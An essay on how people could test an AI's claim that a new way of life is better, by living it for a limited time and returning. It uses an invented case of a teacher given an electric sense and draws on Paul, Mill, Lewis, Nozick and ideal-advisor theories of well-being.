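# Reversible trials of new ways of living proposed by an AI

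## What a reversible trial is and what it is meant to check

In a reversible trial, a person lives in a new way for a limited period, returns to her earlier condition, and judges what she tried. An AI might claim to have found a way for people to live that no human has experienced and that is better than any we know. The trial is meant to let people check that claim without taking the AI's word for it or adopting the new life permanently.

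Mathematicians already have a way to check the results that AI systems bring them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, along with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The hypothesis is the conjecture that solving a certain logic problem, 3-SAT, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had not verified the argument himself but still thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody had found the result in the twenty-seven years since Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi stated the hypothesis, yet other researchers were posting simpler proofs within days. Claims about how to live can't be checked this way, because nobody can write down "this life is better" in a form whose steps a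 machine could verify, and part of the evidence, perhaps most of it, is what the life is like for the person living it.

In an invented case, Ana is a schoolteacher in her forties with a husband, a few old friends and a choir she sings in on Thursdays. An AI has designed a new human sense that would let her feel the weak electric fields that living bodies give off. It has also designed a way of life around that sense, in a small settlement whose members all receive it together. The settlement has work that depends on the sense, and kinds of friendship and conversation that people without it could not take part in. The AI claims that Ana would be better off living there. It offers her ninety days of that life, after which doctors would remove the sense and she would go home.

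### The vampire's offer

The standard account of why such an offer is hard to assess comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. In the version in Oxford University Press's *Vampires and life decisions*, you have one chance to accept a painless bite that will change you permanently. You would gain immortal strength and speed and a range of intense new sense experiences. You would also sleep in a coffin, avoid sunlight and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends, whose interests and lives were much like yours, have already accepted. They tell you, "I'd never go back, even if I could," and say that they cannot explain it to a mere human. When Paul tells the story aloud in *The Transformative Experience*, the friends especially praise their "new sensory capacities," which makes the story similar to Ana's case.

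Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, separates two changes that the bite would make. In an epistemic transformation, a person learns what an experience is like in a way that only having it can teach. Paul's everyday example is the colour of the sky, which nobody could describe to someone who had never seen colour. The person can then also imagine other situations that involve the experience. A personal transformation is a change in someone's core preferences, goals or character. One kind of transformation can happen without the other. A first taste of Vegemite, for example, probably transforms people only epistemically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*. In the cases that interest Paul, the epistemic change tends to lead to the personal one, because once a person knows what the new thing is like, she discovers more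 about it, and those discoveries change what she cares about. Paul's main real-life example is having a child.

This makes trouble for the usual way of choosing, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with a bet of $100 that has an even chance of winning $105. The bet is worth 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100), or $2.50, so a person who maximises expected value takes it. Knowing the odds would not help with the vampire's offer, because the person doesn't know the value of the outcome, which on Paul's view depends heavily on what the outcome is like. Personal transformation adds another problem, because the human and the vampire will value a life in the dark differently and someone has to decide whose valuation to use. Paul suggests that we stop choosing by what we think the future will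 be like and ask whether we want to discover who we will become. That may be a good reason to accept the bite, but it doesn't test whether vampires live better than people do.

### How far imagination and testimony reach

Several philosophers think that Paul underrates how much people can work out in advance. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, reports that becoming a parent was no great revelation to her. She already loved her sister, who was seven years younger, in a partly parental way, and she had watched a close friend raise a first baby and had come to love that baby herself. Harman also points to an ambiguity in saying that a woman cannot know what motherhood will be like. No prospective mother knows whether her baby will sleep well or whether she will have postpartum depression, but she may still know what each would be like if it happened.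 A woman who has been depressed before, for example, knows a good deal about what postpartum depression would be like.

*What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018) treats imagining as a skill that most people hardly practise. Kind admits that she made little effort to imagine parental love before she had children. Skilled imaginers start from experiences they have had and add, subtract and modify, which Kind calls imaginative scaffolding. One of her examples is the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who tested cattle-handling equipment in her head, with different breeds and in different weather. Grandin's designs worked as she had predicted, even though handlers had doubted the drawn plans. Kind argues that if a person can build up from the kinds of love she knows to one she does not, then it is possible in principle to imagine parental love before having children, even if most of us fail to. Grandin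 is perhaps a weaker example than Kind needs, because predicting how cattle will move through a chute is quite different from knowing what a new feeling is like.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that Harman may well have known what being a parent would be like, in which case she had already been transformed before she became one. This reply protects the definition, but Paul also concedes that some people can know this in advance.

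Ana's case is harder. Kind herself says it seems unlikely that we can imagine having an electromagnetic sense, though she tries to soften this with an idea from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Trained musicians can imagine an unfamiliar chord from a list of its notes, while untrained listeners hear a chord as one undivided sound. Colours might have a similar hidden structure, in which case someone could imagine a new colour by combining familiar parts. Kind grants that this depends on a lot of assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats gaining or losing a sense as the case where the replies to Paul are weakest. So Ana can probably imagine a fair amount of her ninety days, such as living among strangers or missing her husband. But she cannot imagine the sense itself, and since the AI has built everything else around it, she cannot say with much confidence how the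 rest would feel either.

She might still rely on other people's reports. Harman describes a mysterious box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, and they are all glad they opened it. They do not seem deluded, and as far as an observer can tell they now live more fulfilling lives. Harman concludes that you can know the box is worth opening with no idea of what is in it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, also argue that we often know enough about a new experience, from its resemblance to past ones, to estimate how desirable it would be. Paul objects that a person who opens the box on these grounds is not basing her choice on what the experience will be like, and that an authentic choice requires values she has assigned for herself. This objection matters less for checking an AI's claim than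 for Paul's own subject, because the check is meant to establish whether the life is good, and second-hand knowledge of that would be enough.

Second-hand knowledge might be a poor guide to Ana's own experience. Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines that half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one therefore does not know that her own chance is a half. Similarly, Ana does not know which of her traits would affect her experience of an electric sense, so she could not tell which earlier participants resembled her in the relevant ways.

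The converts' judgment may also have gone wrong. Paul notes that vampires have a reputation for manipulation and that the bite may have twisted the converts' desires. Paul's *The Paradox of Empathy* develops the point through a changed version of Ulysses and the Sirens. Everyone who has heard the song praises it and speaks of deep truths, but everyone who hasn't thinks the hearers are mentally corrupted, and no neutral observer can settle the matter. The song may alter the faculties a hearer uses to assess it, so her praise is not independent of the change. Ulysses cannot avoid this problem by imagining the song, because imagining it accurately enough to judge it would expose him to the same risk.

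Harman has a more ordinary worry, which does not depend on corruption. A woman who had a son as a teenager may reasonably be glad that she did, because she loves him, even if her life would have gone better had she waited. Her gladness comes from an attachment that she did not have when she made the choice. Harman proposes asking such witnesses for their reasons. A mother's testimony is weak evidence about which life is better if her main reason is that otherwise she would not have had this child, but it can be strong evidence if she has weighed the good and bad in her own life against what the other would have held.

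Harman's remedy can't yet help with Ana's settlement, because no human has lived the life that the AI describes. Someone has to try it before there is anyone to question. The vampires' testimony also has a flaw that questioning can't fix, because none of them has ever become human again. The friend who would never go back is judging by a vampire's tastes. Someone who had been a vampire for ninety days and was human again would be a different kind of witness, and a reversible trial is a way to produce one.

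### The steps of a trial

In Ana's case the trial would run as follows.

1. Record the baseline. Ana sets down what she values, how good she thinks her present life is and what she expects of the new one. Doctors test her senses and abilities, so that they can tell later whether these have come back.
2. Enter. The doctors give her the new sense and she moves to the settlement.
3. Live the new way. For ninety days she works there, makes friends or fails to, and gets through the dull afternoons as well as the good ones.
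4. Return. The doctors remove the sense, undo whatever other changes they can, and Ana goes home to her husband and her classroom.
5. Give a verdict. Ana judges whether the life she tried is better than her earlier one.

Ana has to record her baseline views before the trial starts, because afterwards she could only reconstruct what she used to think. She also has to wait until she has gone back to her old way of living before she gives her verdict, since on day eighty-nine she would still be answering as someone the trial had won over.

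Philosophers who write about these changes often speak of different selves. For Paul, one person persists throughout as a chain of selves, each with its own core preferences and values. Her cases need a self before the change and a self after it, and a reversible trial adds a third. The baseline self is Ana before the trial, with her original values and abilities. The trial self is Ana during the ninety days, with her electric sense and any new values it has brought. The returned self is Ana after the doctors have undone the change as far as they can. These selves may well disagree. The baseline self might dread giving up the choir, the trial self might find singing thin and rather sad, and the returned self might enjoy the choir again while remembering why she once did not.

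How closely the returned self resembles the baseline self depends on how much the return undoes. Full restoration would put Ana back in exactly the state she was in before, memory included, though she would then seem to have nothing to report. Restoration except for memory would return her abilities and values to what they were but let her keep her memories of the ninety days. Restoration of options, the loosest grade, would reopen her job, marriage and house to her, but she may return to them a somewhat different woman. Paul warns that choices can seem reversible when in an important sense they are not, because a person can undo an action without undoing what the experience did to her. An emigrant, for example, can fly home and still be changed by having lived abroad. A trial could therefore aim at restoration except for memory and achieve only restoration of options.

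### Trying an experience and trying a way of living

None of this is necessary for small things. Paul observes that people can just try an unfamiliar food and move on if they dislike it. If the AI had designed only a new colour, Ana could look at it for a minute and know most of what she needed to know.

A way of living takes longer to sample because it includes work, relationships and commitments. Tasting durian might have one distinctive quality that a first bite reveals, but Kind doubts that being a parent does. Parenthood is an experience with many parts, spread over years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about love. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, but after decades together a person may find that she could not have imagined such closeness beforehand. In ninety days, Ana would get through only a small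 part of a change like that.

A fixed end date can also make commitments hard to test. Ana and everyone she meets know from her first day that she will leave on her ninetieth. She may still make friends, but she may learn little from them about what friendship in the settlement would be like if she were staying. Counting her pleasant days would not be enough to judge the life there either. Harman suspects that parenthood can lower a person's everyday happiness and still be worth more to them than the alternative, because of the meaning it has. Ana could have the opposite experience. She might enjoy the new sense every hour she had it, but find the work pointless or find that nobody there needed her. Her verdict would have to take all of this into account.

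## Why the judgment of someone who has tried both lives should count

When Ana comes home, her husband, her doctors and her friends will all have views on whether the settlement was good for her. A reversible trial gives her own view more weight than theirs. The argument for doing so is an old one:

1. Nobody can judge certain goods without being acquainted with them.
2. Someone who has lived in both ways is acquainted with the goods of both.
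3. Her preference between the two lives is therefore the best evidence available about which is better.

Calling her judgment the "best available" is a modest claim, since it allows that she could be wrong. Even so, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A person could know both lives well and still be unable to weigh them, perhaps because living one of them has changed her.

### Plato's philosopher and Mill's competent judges

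In Book IX of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a lover of money, a lover of honour and a lover of wisdom, each of whom claims that his own life is the most pleasant. The money-lover thinks learning is worthless unless it pays. The honour-lover thinks money is vulgar and learning is smoke unless it brings him a reputation. Socrates proposes to judge between them by experience, intelligence and discussion. The philosopher has the most experience, because he has had to taste the pleasures of gain since childhood, and because honour comes to anyone who succeeds in his aims. The money-lover has never needed to taste the pleasure of understanding how things are, and would find it hard even if he were eager. Socrates adds that only the philosopher has combined experience with intelligence, and that discussion is the philosopher's own tool. He therefore accepts the philosopher's ranking, which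 puts wisdom first, honour second and gain last.

A banker might object that the philosopher has only sampled the pleasures of money and has never lived as someone whose main aim is profit. Ana's ninety days answer this objection better than the philosopher's childhood does, because she works in the settlement and lives among its people. But to know the life as the residents know it, she may have to start caring about what they care about. A proper test could therefore require her to change somewhat as a person, which would also make the result harder to trust.

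John Stuart Mill gave the argument its best-known form in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill thought that pleasure and freedom from pain were the only things desirable as ends, but that some kinds of pleasure were better than others. To tell which, he proposed asking people who had experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they would keep it even if it brought more discontent, and would not trade it for any amount of the other, it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. Mill therefore concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". If a fool or a pig disagrees, Mill argued, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

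Mill's judges must be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and they should be in the habit of observing themselves. If they disagree, the majority decides. He applies the test to whole "modes of existence" as well as to single pleasures, but only to judge how agreeable they are, not their moral qualities or consequences. Ana's verdict is therefore one vote. The AI's claim would need support from many returned participants, and even a unanimous vote would not show that the settlement treats outsiders fairly.

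Mill treats this judgment as final because he thinks there is no other way to settle the question. To find out which of two pains is sharper, we can only ask people who have felt both. That is a fair defence of the word "available" in the argument's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the judges are right.

Medical evidence gives some support to the first premise. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, a philosophical defence of radical human enhancement, Bostrom (2008) points out that many able-bodied people think they would rather die than live as paraplegics, whereas most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. The able-bodied seem to underestimate how far people adapt. Bostrom also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% of them would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most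 one month in twelve. The people who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more time.

These findings support the first premise by showing that outsiders can badly misjudge a life, but they support the conclusion less strongly. Bostrom calls the reasoning from old people's wish to go on living a kind of Millian best-judge argument. He notes that it would be weaker if the fear of death were irrational, because people close to death might feel that fear most. He raises a similar doubt about talent. Gifted musicians may be keener than others to become more musical because they know what music offers, but they may also have become so good because they were unusually keen to begin with. Similarly, if a trial relied on volunteers and most of them came back in favour of the settlement, that might partly reflect who had signed up.

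### An hour as an angel and a life as a pig

The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley imagined something close to a reversible trial. In a remark that Bostrom uses as an epigraph, Berkeley supposes that we learn what it is "to be an angel for one hour". He thinks we would then loathe returning even to the brightest throne on earth far more than we would now loathe entering a dungeon or a tomb. In a sermon he preached in Dublin at twenty-two, Berkeley warns that if God gave us new faculties and a taste of heaven, we would lose our relish for this world and pine for the next. We would also stop being free agents, because we would do or suffer anything to get back to heaven.

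Mill requires the judge to be equally capable of enjoying both lives. The returned angel fails this condition because it can no longer enjoy anything on earth, so its loathing is weaker evidence for heaven than it seems. A strong preference can come from a damaged capacity for enjoyment as well as from a good comparison, as the example of heroin suggests.

Plato noticed a milder version of the problem. Shortly after the argument about the three lives, Socrates observes that sick people call health the sweetest thing, although they hardly noticed it when they were well. He concludes that a neutral state seems pleasant compared with pain and painful compared with pleasure. Ana's classroom might be as good as it was before she left and still seem dull in her first week home, so her doctors should ask her again a few months later.

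A dialogue by Plutarch offers an ancient counterexample to Mill's pig, who knows only its own side. Odysseus asks the sorceress Circe to restore the Greeks she has turned into animals. Circe tells him to ask them first, and she gives the power of speech to a pig named Gryllus. Gryllus refuses to be a man again. He says he has tried both lives and the animal's is better. Animals, he argues, are brave without laws or shame to force them, and they want little beyond what nature requires. As a man he was dazzled by gold and envied Odysseus his fine clothes. Now he walks past gold as he would any other stone, and after a meal he would rather lie in deep, soft mud than on an expensive bed.

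Mill doesn't discuss Gryllus, but he has a reply to cases like this. He concedes that many people begin with a youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and later sink into indolence and selfishness, but he denies that they choose the lower pleasures over the higher. He believes that by the time they devote themselves to the lower ones they can no longer enjoy anything else, because the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant" that dies from lack of use. On this view Gryllus is turning down pleasures he can no longer have, so he is not a competent judge.

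But this reply could defend Mill against any result. If preferring the mud proves that someone has lost the higher capacity, then no competent judge can ever prefer it. Mill needs a sign of the loss that doesn't depend on the preference, and Gryllus doesn't obviously show one. He discusses courage and temperance at length and, if anything, argues better than Odysseus.

A trial can provide an independent check on Ana's judgment, because her doctors tested her abilities before she left. If she prefers the settlement and can still hear when the altos go flat, follow a long novel and enjoy an evening with her husband, then a loss of her old abilities can't easily explain her preference.

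The harder problem for Ana is that once the doctors have removed the electric sense, she can no longer enjoy the new life she is judging, so she fails Mill's condition, just as Gryllus may. During the trial she has both the new sense and her old ones, which makes her a better judge in that respect, but her values may have shifted and she is no longer living her old life. At no stage is she exactly the judge Mill describes. After her return, though, she has the advantage of having once been able to enjoy both lives and of judging from back in the old one, whereas Gryllus gives his verdict while still a pig.

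### Lewis's theory and goods that may already be our values

Mill treats the preferences of experienced people as a test of which pleasures are better. The philosopher David Lewis went further and defined value partly in terms of people's attitudes. His *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) starts from the formula that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The theory then needs an account of what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

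For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes wants to smoke but does not value smoking. The main ideal condition for valuing is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as vividly and accurately as possible what it would be like for the thing to be real. Someone who has little idea what it would be like to live without loyalty or love may still admire such a life, but her admiration is hardly any evidence of whether it is a value. Lewis calls the theory subjective because it explains value by our attitudes. We can still be wrong about value, because we can be wrong about what we would want if we were properly acquainted with something.

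Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, uses Lewis's theory to answer the complaint that radical enhancement asks people to give up human values for alien ones. Bostrom thinks that human ways of living are a tiny part of what is possible. Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophy, and we may likewise be unable to grasp those of beings more capable than we are. He lists senses that humans lack, including the ability of some animals to detect electricity. On Lewis's theory, a good that depends on such a sense could already be a value for Ana, before anyone has altered her. It would be one if she is now disposed to want to want it once she is fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. She doesn't want it now because she lacks the faculties she would need to become acquainted with it.

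This shows only that such values are possible. It gives no reason to believe that the settlement contains one, and an AI could say of any strange life that Ana would want it if she understood it. A trial helps because it lets her live for a while in a way she cannot imagine. Her return matters too, because Lewis's formula, as Bostrom applies it, concerns the dispositions she has now. If the ninety days replaced those dispositions with others, her enthusiasm on day eighty-nine would show only what her trial self values. If she returned to her old dispositions and still remembered the life, she would be much closer to the person the theory is about.

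Bostrom recommends exploring gradually for a related reason. People may be willing to give up parts of themselves for a better life, but they may not know which parts until they know the alternatives well. He therefore thinks that a "careful, incremental exploration" may be indispensable, although we could also learn from one another's experiences and from works of the imagination. He adds that a person can probably remain herself more easily when she gains capacities than when she loses them, provided that she keeps her most important memories, activities and feelings. By that standard, Ana's extra sense is a fairly cautious step, while Gryllus was reckless to give up his human body and most of his human interests all at once.

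A favourable verdict might still reflect only habit. In his companion paper to Lewis's in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston), Michael Smith contrasts loving justice with loving Leningrad. Someone who grows up in Leningrad will love Leningrad, just as someone who grows up in Berlin will love Berlin, and neither is making a mistake. Where people lived explains these attachments, but it would be odd to ask for a justification. Smith thinks justice is different, because we suppose that it merits our devotion and that a person who cares nothing for it has gone wrong. If Ana comes to love the settlement as people love their home town, her preference is sincere and well informed, but it gives her sister no reason to move there. Ana's reasons would show which kind of love it was. "I got used to the place" would point to habit, whereas a description of what the residents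 understand about one another through their new sense might appeal to someone who had never been there.

### What the verdict is supposed to track

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care what a better-informed version of a person would want. He compares the question to telling the time. We keep a watch's battery charged because there is a correct time and a weak battery makes the watch drift from it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery would not matter, because whatever the watch showed would be right. Enoch argues that ideal conditions make obvious sense when a response tracks an independent fact, but lose this rationale when the response creates the fact. The response creates the fact in theories like Lewis's and in ideal-advisor theory, the view that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version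 of her would want her to want. If wanting makes things good, it isn't clear why Ana's present wants should not settle the matter.

A defender could reply that ordinary wants already have conditions. Ana wants to live in the settlement provided it is roughly as she pictures it, so correcting her picture serves a want she already has. This reply works well for plain mistakes, such as believing that the settlement is by the sea, but less well for the new wants that living there would give her, because those weren't part of what she wanted before she left.

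Some precautions seem sensible in a trial, such as waiting for the contrast to wear off, testing Ana's capacities and comparing her verdict with those of other participants. These are ways of making her verdict more accurate, so they make most sense if there is something about the two lives for her to get right. Someone who thinks that Ana's informed preference makes a life better for her has to explain why one informed preference should count and another, formed a week earlier, should not. David Sobel has raised a different objection to such theories, that one judge may be unable to take in both lives fairly.

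### What a good life consists of, and the experience machine

How much Ana's verdict can show also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasure and the absence of pain do. Ana can tell us very well how her days felt, but she may not prefer the life that gave her more pleasure. Mill himself says that people with higher faculties are harder to satisfy, and that they refuse to sink to a lower kind of life mainly out of a sense of dignity. Ana might be happier at home and still prefer the settlement, because life without the sense now seems to her a kind of blindness. A strict hedonist should then set her preference aside and ask how she felt from day to day.

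Her preference carries most weight on desire theories, according to which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or, in the more careful versions, what she would want if she were well informed. The returned self's considered preference is close to what these theories are about. Even on these theories, though, she can be wrong about whether she got what she wanted. Ana wants her husband to be all right while she is away, and that desire is satisfied if he is all right, whether or not she believes he is.

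Objective-list theorists think that certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. They can take Ana's report as evidence that she had friends and did difficult work, but she could be mistaken about whether the friends were sincere or the work was useful. She might also give these things too much or too little weight.

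The experience machine in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) illustrates the disagreement between these views. Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain to make you think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would not know that you were in the tank. Nozick expects most people to refuse because they want to do things rather than just experience doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and they don't want to be confined to a human-made reality.

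Nozick's machine also has a way out. Vlad quotes the passage at length in *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*. Users choose their experiences for the next two years, then spend ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank before choosing again. A user on one of these breaks has lived both ways. If she remembers the two years, she satisfies both premises of the argument, and she now also knows about the tank. Suppose she signs up again every two years until she dies. A hedonist will say that she chose well, but she never wrote the novel she remembers writing, and the friend she remembers never existed. Her repeated verdict shows that life in the tank felt wonderful, which nobody doubted. If she wanted to be a novelist, or if real friendship is good in itself, her life lacked something that she could not discover by going back into the tank.

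People's reluctance to plug in is weaker evidence for Nozick's view than it first appears. Vlad describes a survey in which the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice, asking people to imagine that their present life was a simulation they could leave. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% wanted to stay connected. Half of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco wanted to stay, as did 46% of those told nothing about their real life. That last figure rose to 59% when De Brigard added that life outside was not at all like the life they had known. If contact with reality mattered above everything else, most people in every group should have chosen to leave. De Brigard's explanation is that people favour whatever life they already have.

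That bias affects how to read a verdict. Ana gives hers after returning to her old life, so if she prefers home, that could be partly because it is familiar. If she prefers the settlement instead, familiarity is unlikely to be the reason.

Vlad would make the test fairer by letting people use the machine for about an hour at a time, keep their memories, and leave whenever they liked. She predicts that far more people would accept this offer than Nozick's, and that many would gradually neglect their families and friends, telling themselves that they could always go back. Nobody has run this experiment, but her prediction is plausible. If she is right, many people who know both lives would keep choosing the one that may be worse for them.

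Ana's settlement differs from a tank because its other residents are real people and the electric fields she feels are really there. Still, whether her life there would be good depends partly on things she couldn't feel, such as whether her friends liked her or were only being kind to a visitor. Somebody would have to ask her friends to find that out.

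## Ways to design the trial: one life after another, erased memory, or copies

So far, Ana has gone to the settlement remembering her life at home and come back remembering the settlement. Her doctors could instead block her memories of home while she is away, so that she lives much as the other residents do, and restore them at the end. If it ever became possible to copy a person, one Ana could live in the settlement while another stayed at home, and the two could compare their experiences. Philosophers have examined these arrangements in some detail to understand what it means for something to be good for a person. One popular answer relies on somebody who knows what it is like to live several different lives.

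### The ideal advisor

The answer goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, he looked for a better guide than actual desire, because people often want things that disappoint them once they have them. He considered defining a man's good as whatever he would seek if he foresaw the consequences and could fully imagine them. But some ways of living change what people want, so a man might come to desire a lesser good and die without regretting it. To rule this out, Sidgwick specified what the man would want now if he could accurately foresee and imagine the results of every course open to him. Sidgwick thought this an intelligible account of a person's good, though he preferred one that also included a command of reason to pursue it. By his standard, Ana's good depends on what she would want today if she could see both lives clearly.

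In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy.

In 1986, Peter Railton separated the person who judges from the person whose good is in question. He imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. This turns her into A+. We then ask A+ what she would want herself to want if she were back in A's position. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

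It matters that A+ gives advice rather than choosing for herself. Elson, in the review *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, imagines wanting to catch the next train to London without knowing the platform. A fully informed version of him would have no reason to look at the departures board, but would tell him to look. Connie Rosati (1995) named accounts based on this kind of advice ideal-advisor theories.

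Lonnie-Plus's task is easy because Lonnie already knows what milk tastes like, and the only other knowledge required is medical. An Ana-Plus would have to know what it is like to live with an electric sense. Railton stipulates that the advisor has this sort of knowledge, although he admits in a footnote that giving it to her might disturb the psychology we are trying to measure. David Sobel questioned how she could acquire it.

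### One life after another

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (posting as crazy88) summarised his argument on the forum LessWrong and published a citable version in 2013. The argument rests on two claims: a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. If both are true, the advisor has to live those lives, and it matters how she does so.

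In the serial design, she goes through the lives on the advisor's list one after another and remembers the earlier ones. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006), a thesis about how good lives feel from the inside, gives an example of how these memories would change her experience of later lives. Suppose every life on the list includes the year 1963, and John F. Kennedy is assassinated in several of them. The news would shock her the first time. After that she would half expect it, so she would no longer be having the experience of the person whose life she was sampling.

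Ana's ninety days are serial in this sense. She arrives after more than forty years without the electric sense, so she will probably be amazed when she feels a neighbour's field change as he grows upset. Someone who had grown up in the settlement would hardly notice. Ana may therefore overestimate how good the sense is to live with, or homesickness may make her underestimate it. When she goes home, she doesn't return to quite the same life, because she now remembers living another one.

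Experimenters know how to reduce effects like these. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours and is equally hungry each time, and the experimenters vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first flavour. Sobel uses the test to answer Enoch, who argued that people who think wanting makes things good have no reason to idealise anyone's wants. The precautions give the taster a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour is like for her, so her preference is about the actual ice cream. They do this without assuming that one flavour is really the best. Giving her that more accurate idea seems a good reason to idealise, at least in simple cases.

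Only some of this carries over to Ana. If the AI had proposed three new lives, the organisers could assign a group of participants to each of the six possible orders. But every participant would still have lived her own life first, and the effects of a marriage can't be cleared the way a sip of water clears a taste. Varying the order also corrects only the average. It might show that people rate the settlement higher when it comes last, but Ana goes through the lives in one order, and nobody can tell how she would have judged them in another.

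### Forgetting each life before the next

The amnesia design tries to remove this bias by making the advisor forget. She lives each life with no memory of the others and recovers all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to a dream that a person takes for reality while it lasts and remembers vividly when she wakes. For Ana it would go like this:

1. Doctors give her the electric sense and block her memories of home. She lives in the settlement for ninety days.
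2. They remove the sense and block her memories of the settlement. She lives at home for another ninety days.
3. They restore both sets of memories, and she compares the two lives.

This would also solve a problem with the ordinary trial, in which Ana and her neighbours all know when she is leaving. If she did not know she was a visitor, she could commit to people and projects there. But someone would have to invent a past for her or explain why she had none, and her neighbours would have to keep the secret. Her friendships would then rest on a deception, so they would be poor evidence of how good friendship in the settlement is.

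Sobel thought that amnesia was the most plausible way to give an advisor the experience she needs, but he still found it inadequate. As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, suddenly remembering a life from one point of view may be very unlike living it from another. Suppose that in the settlement Ana loved to sit in silence with her friends, because each could feel how calm the others were. She now remembers those evenings as a woman who lacks that sense and finds long silences awkward, so the memories may not bring back the intimacy. When she finally compares the lives, she may be in a frame of mind that she never quite had while living either of them.

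Sobel also worried that the process might drive the advisor insane. Stipulating a sane advisor may not solve the problem. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest that anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her might break down, in which case a sane advisor would be too different to count. The danger is smaller in a trial, because Ana has to absorb only ninety days, or twice that, while the theory's advisor has to absorb every life the person could have led. Even so, Ana could find it very distressing to learn that she had forgotten her husband for three months.

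Two further objections apply whether or not the advisor forgets anything. The first is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so there is a different fully informed version of her for each stage of her life, and these versions may disagree. Campbell asks whether we should consult an idealised Susan at five, at twenty or at her present age of fifty. Waiting until the end of her life would not help, because she could reach many different ends. Picking one version seems arbitrary, and to combine them we would have to decide how much weight to give each one's preferences. Ana might have loved the settlement for its strangeness at twenty-two but find it tiring at seventy.

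The other objection is that an advisor who has known far better lives might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare her to someone judging her own life after an accident has severely damaged her mind. Her present life may seem worthless next to her old one, even if it is quite good on its own. After her return, Ana could make a milder version of this mistake, much as Berkeley's angel did. Her doctors should therefore ask her separately whether her life at home is good and whether it is worse than life in the settlement.

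### Whether anyone can stand outside both lives

All this assumes that the advisor could compare the lives if the memories came back intact and she stayed sane. Rosati doubts it, and asks whether we can evaluate our options at all except from the standpoints of the lives they would give us.

Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains the paper's argument with a choice between licorice and peach ice cream. Eating the licorice leaves a person with the same tastes she would have had if she had chosen peach. But if she chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity to them, she is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, most people would already have to be the kind of person suited to it. An advisor who could appreciate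 both would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no character of her own, and it is hard to see how she would then prefer one to the other. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Rosati also argues that an ordinary person might have no reason to care what her advisor wants for her, because the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. Don Loeb (1995) finds a similar problem in the theories of Brandt and Railton. He thinks two intuitions make such theories attractive, one of which is that what is good for a person is connected to what would motivate her, and he argues that no single theory can satisfy both.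 He also has practical doubts, such as whether a person could learn enough in several lifetimes.

These arguments do less damage to a trial than to a theory. Norlin points out that Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine an ideal advisor leads to trouble, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to theories that require the advisor to know everything about a person's options. A theory could instead ask what the person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. Ana needs to know only a little more than most people do, and she does not have to take advice from an imaginary stranger, because the woman who comes home will live with the result. Rosati's doubt about comparing the lives still applies to Ana, though, if she would need one character to enjoy the settlement and another to enjoy home.

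### How accurate the judge needs to be

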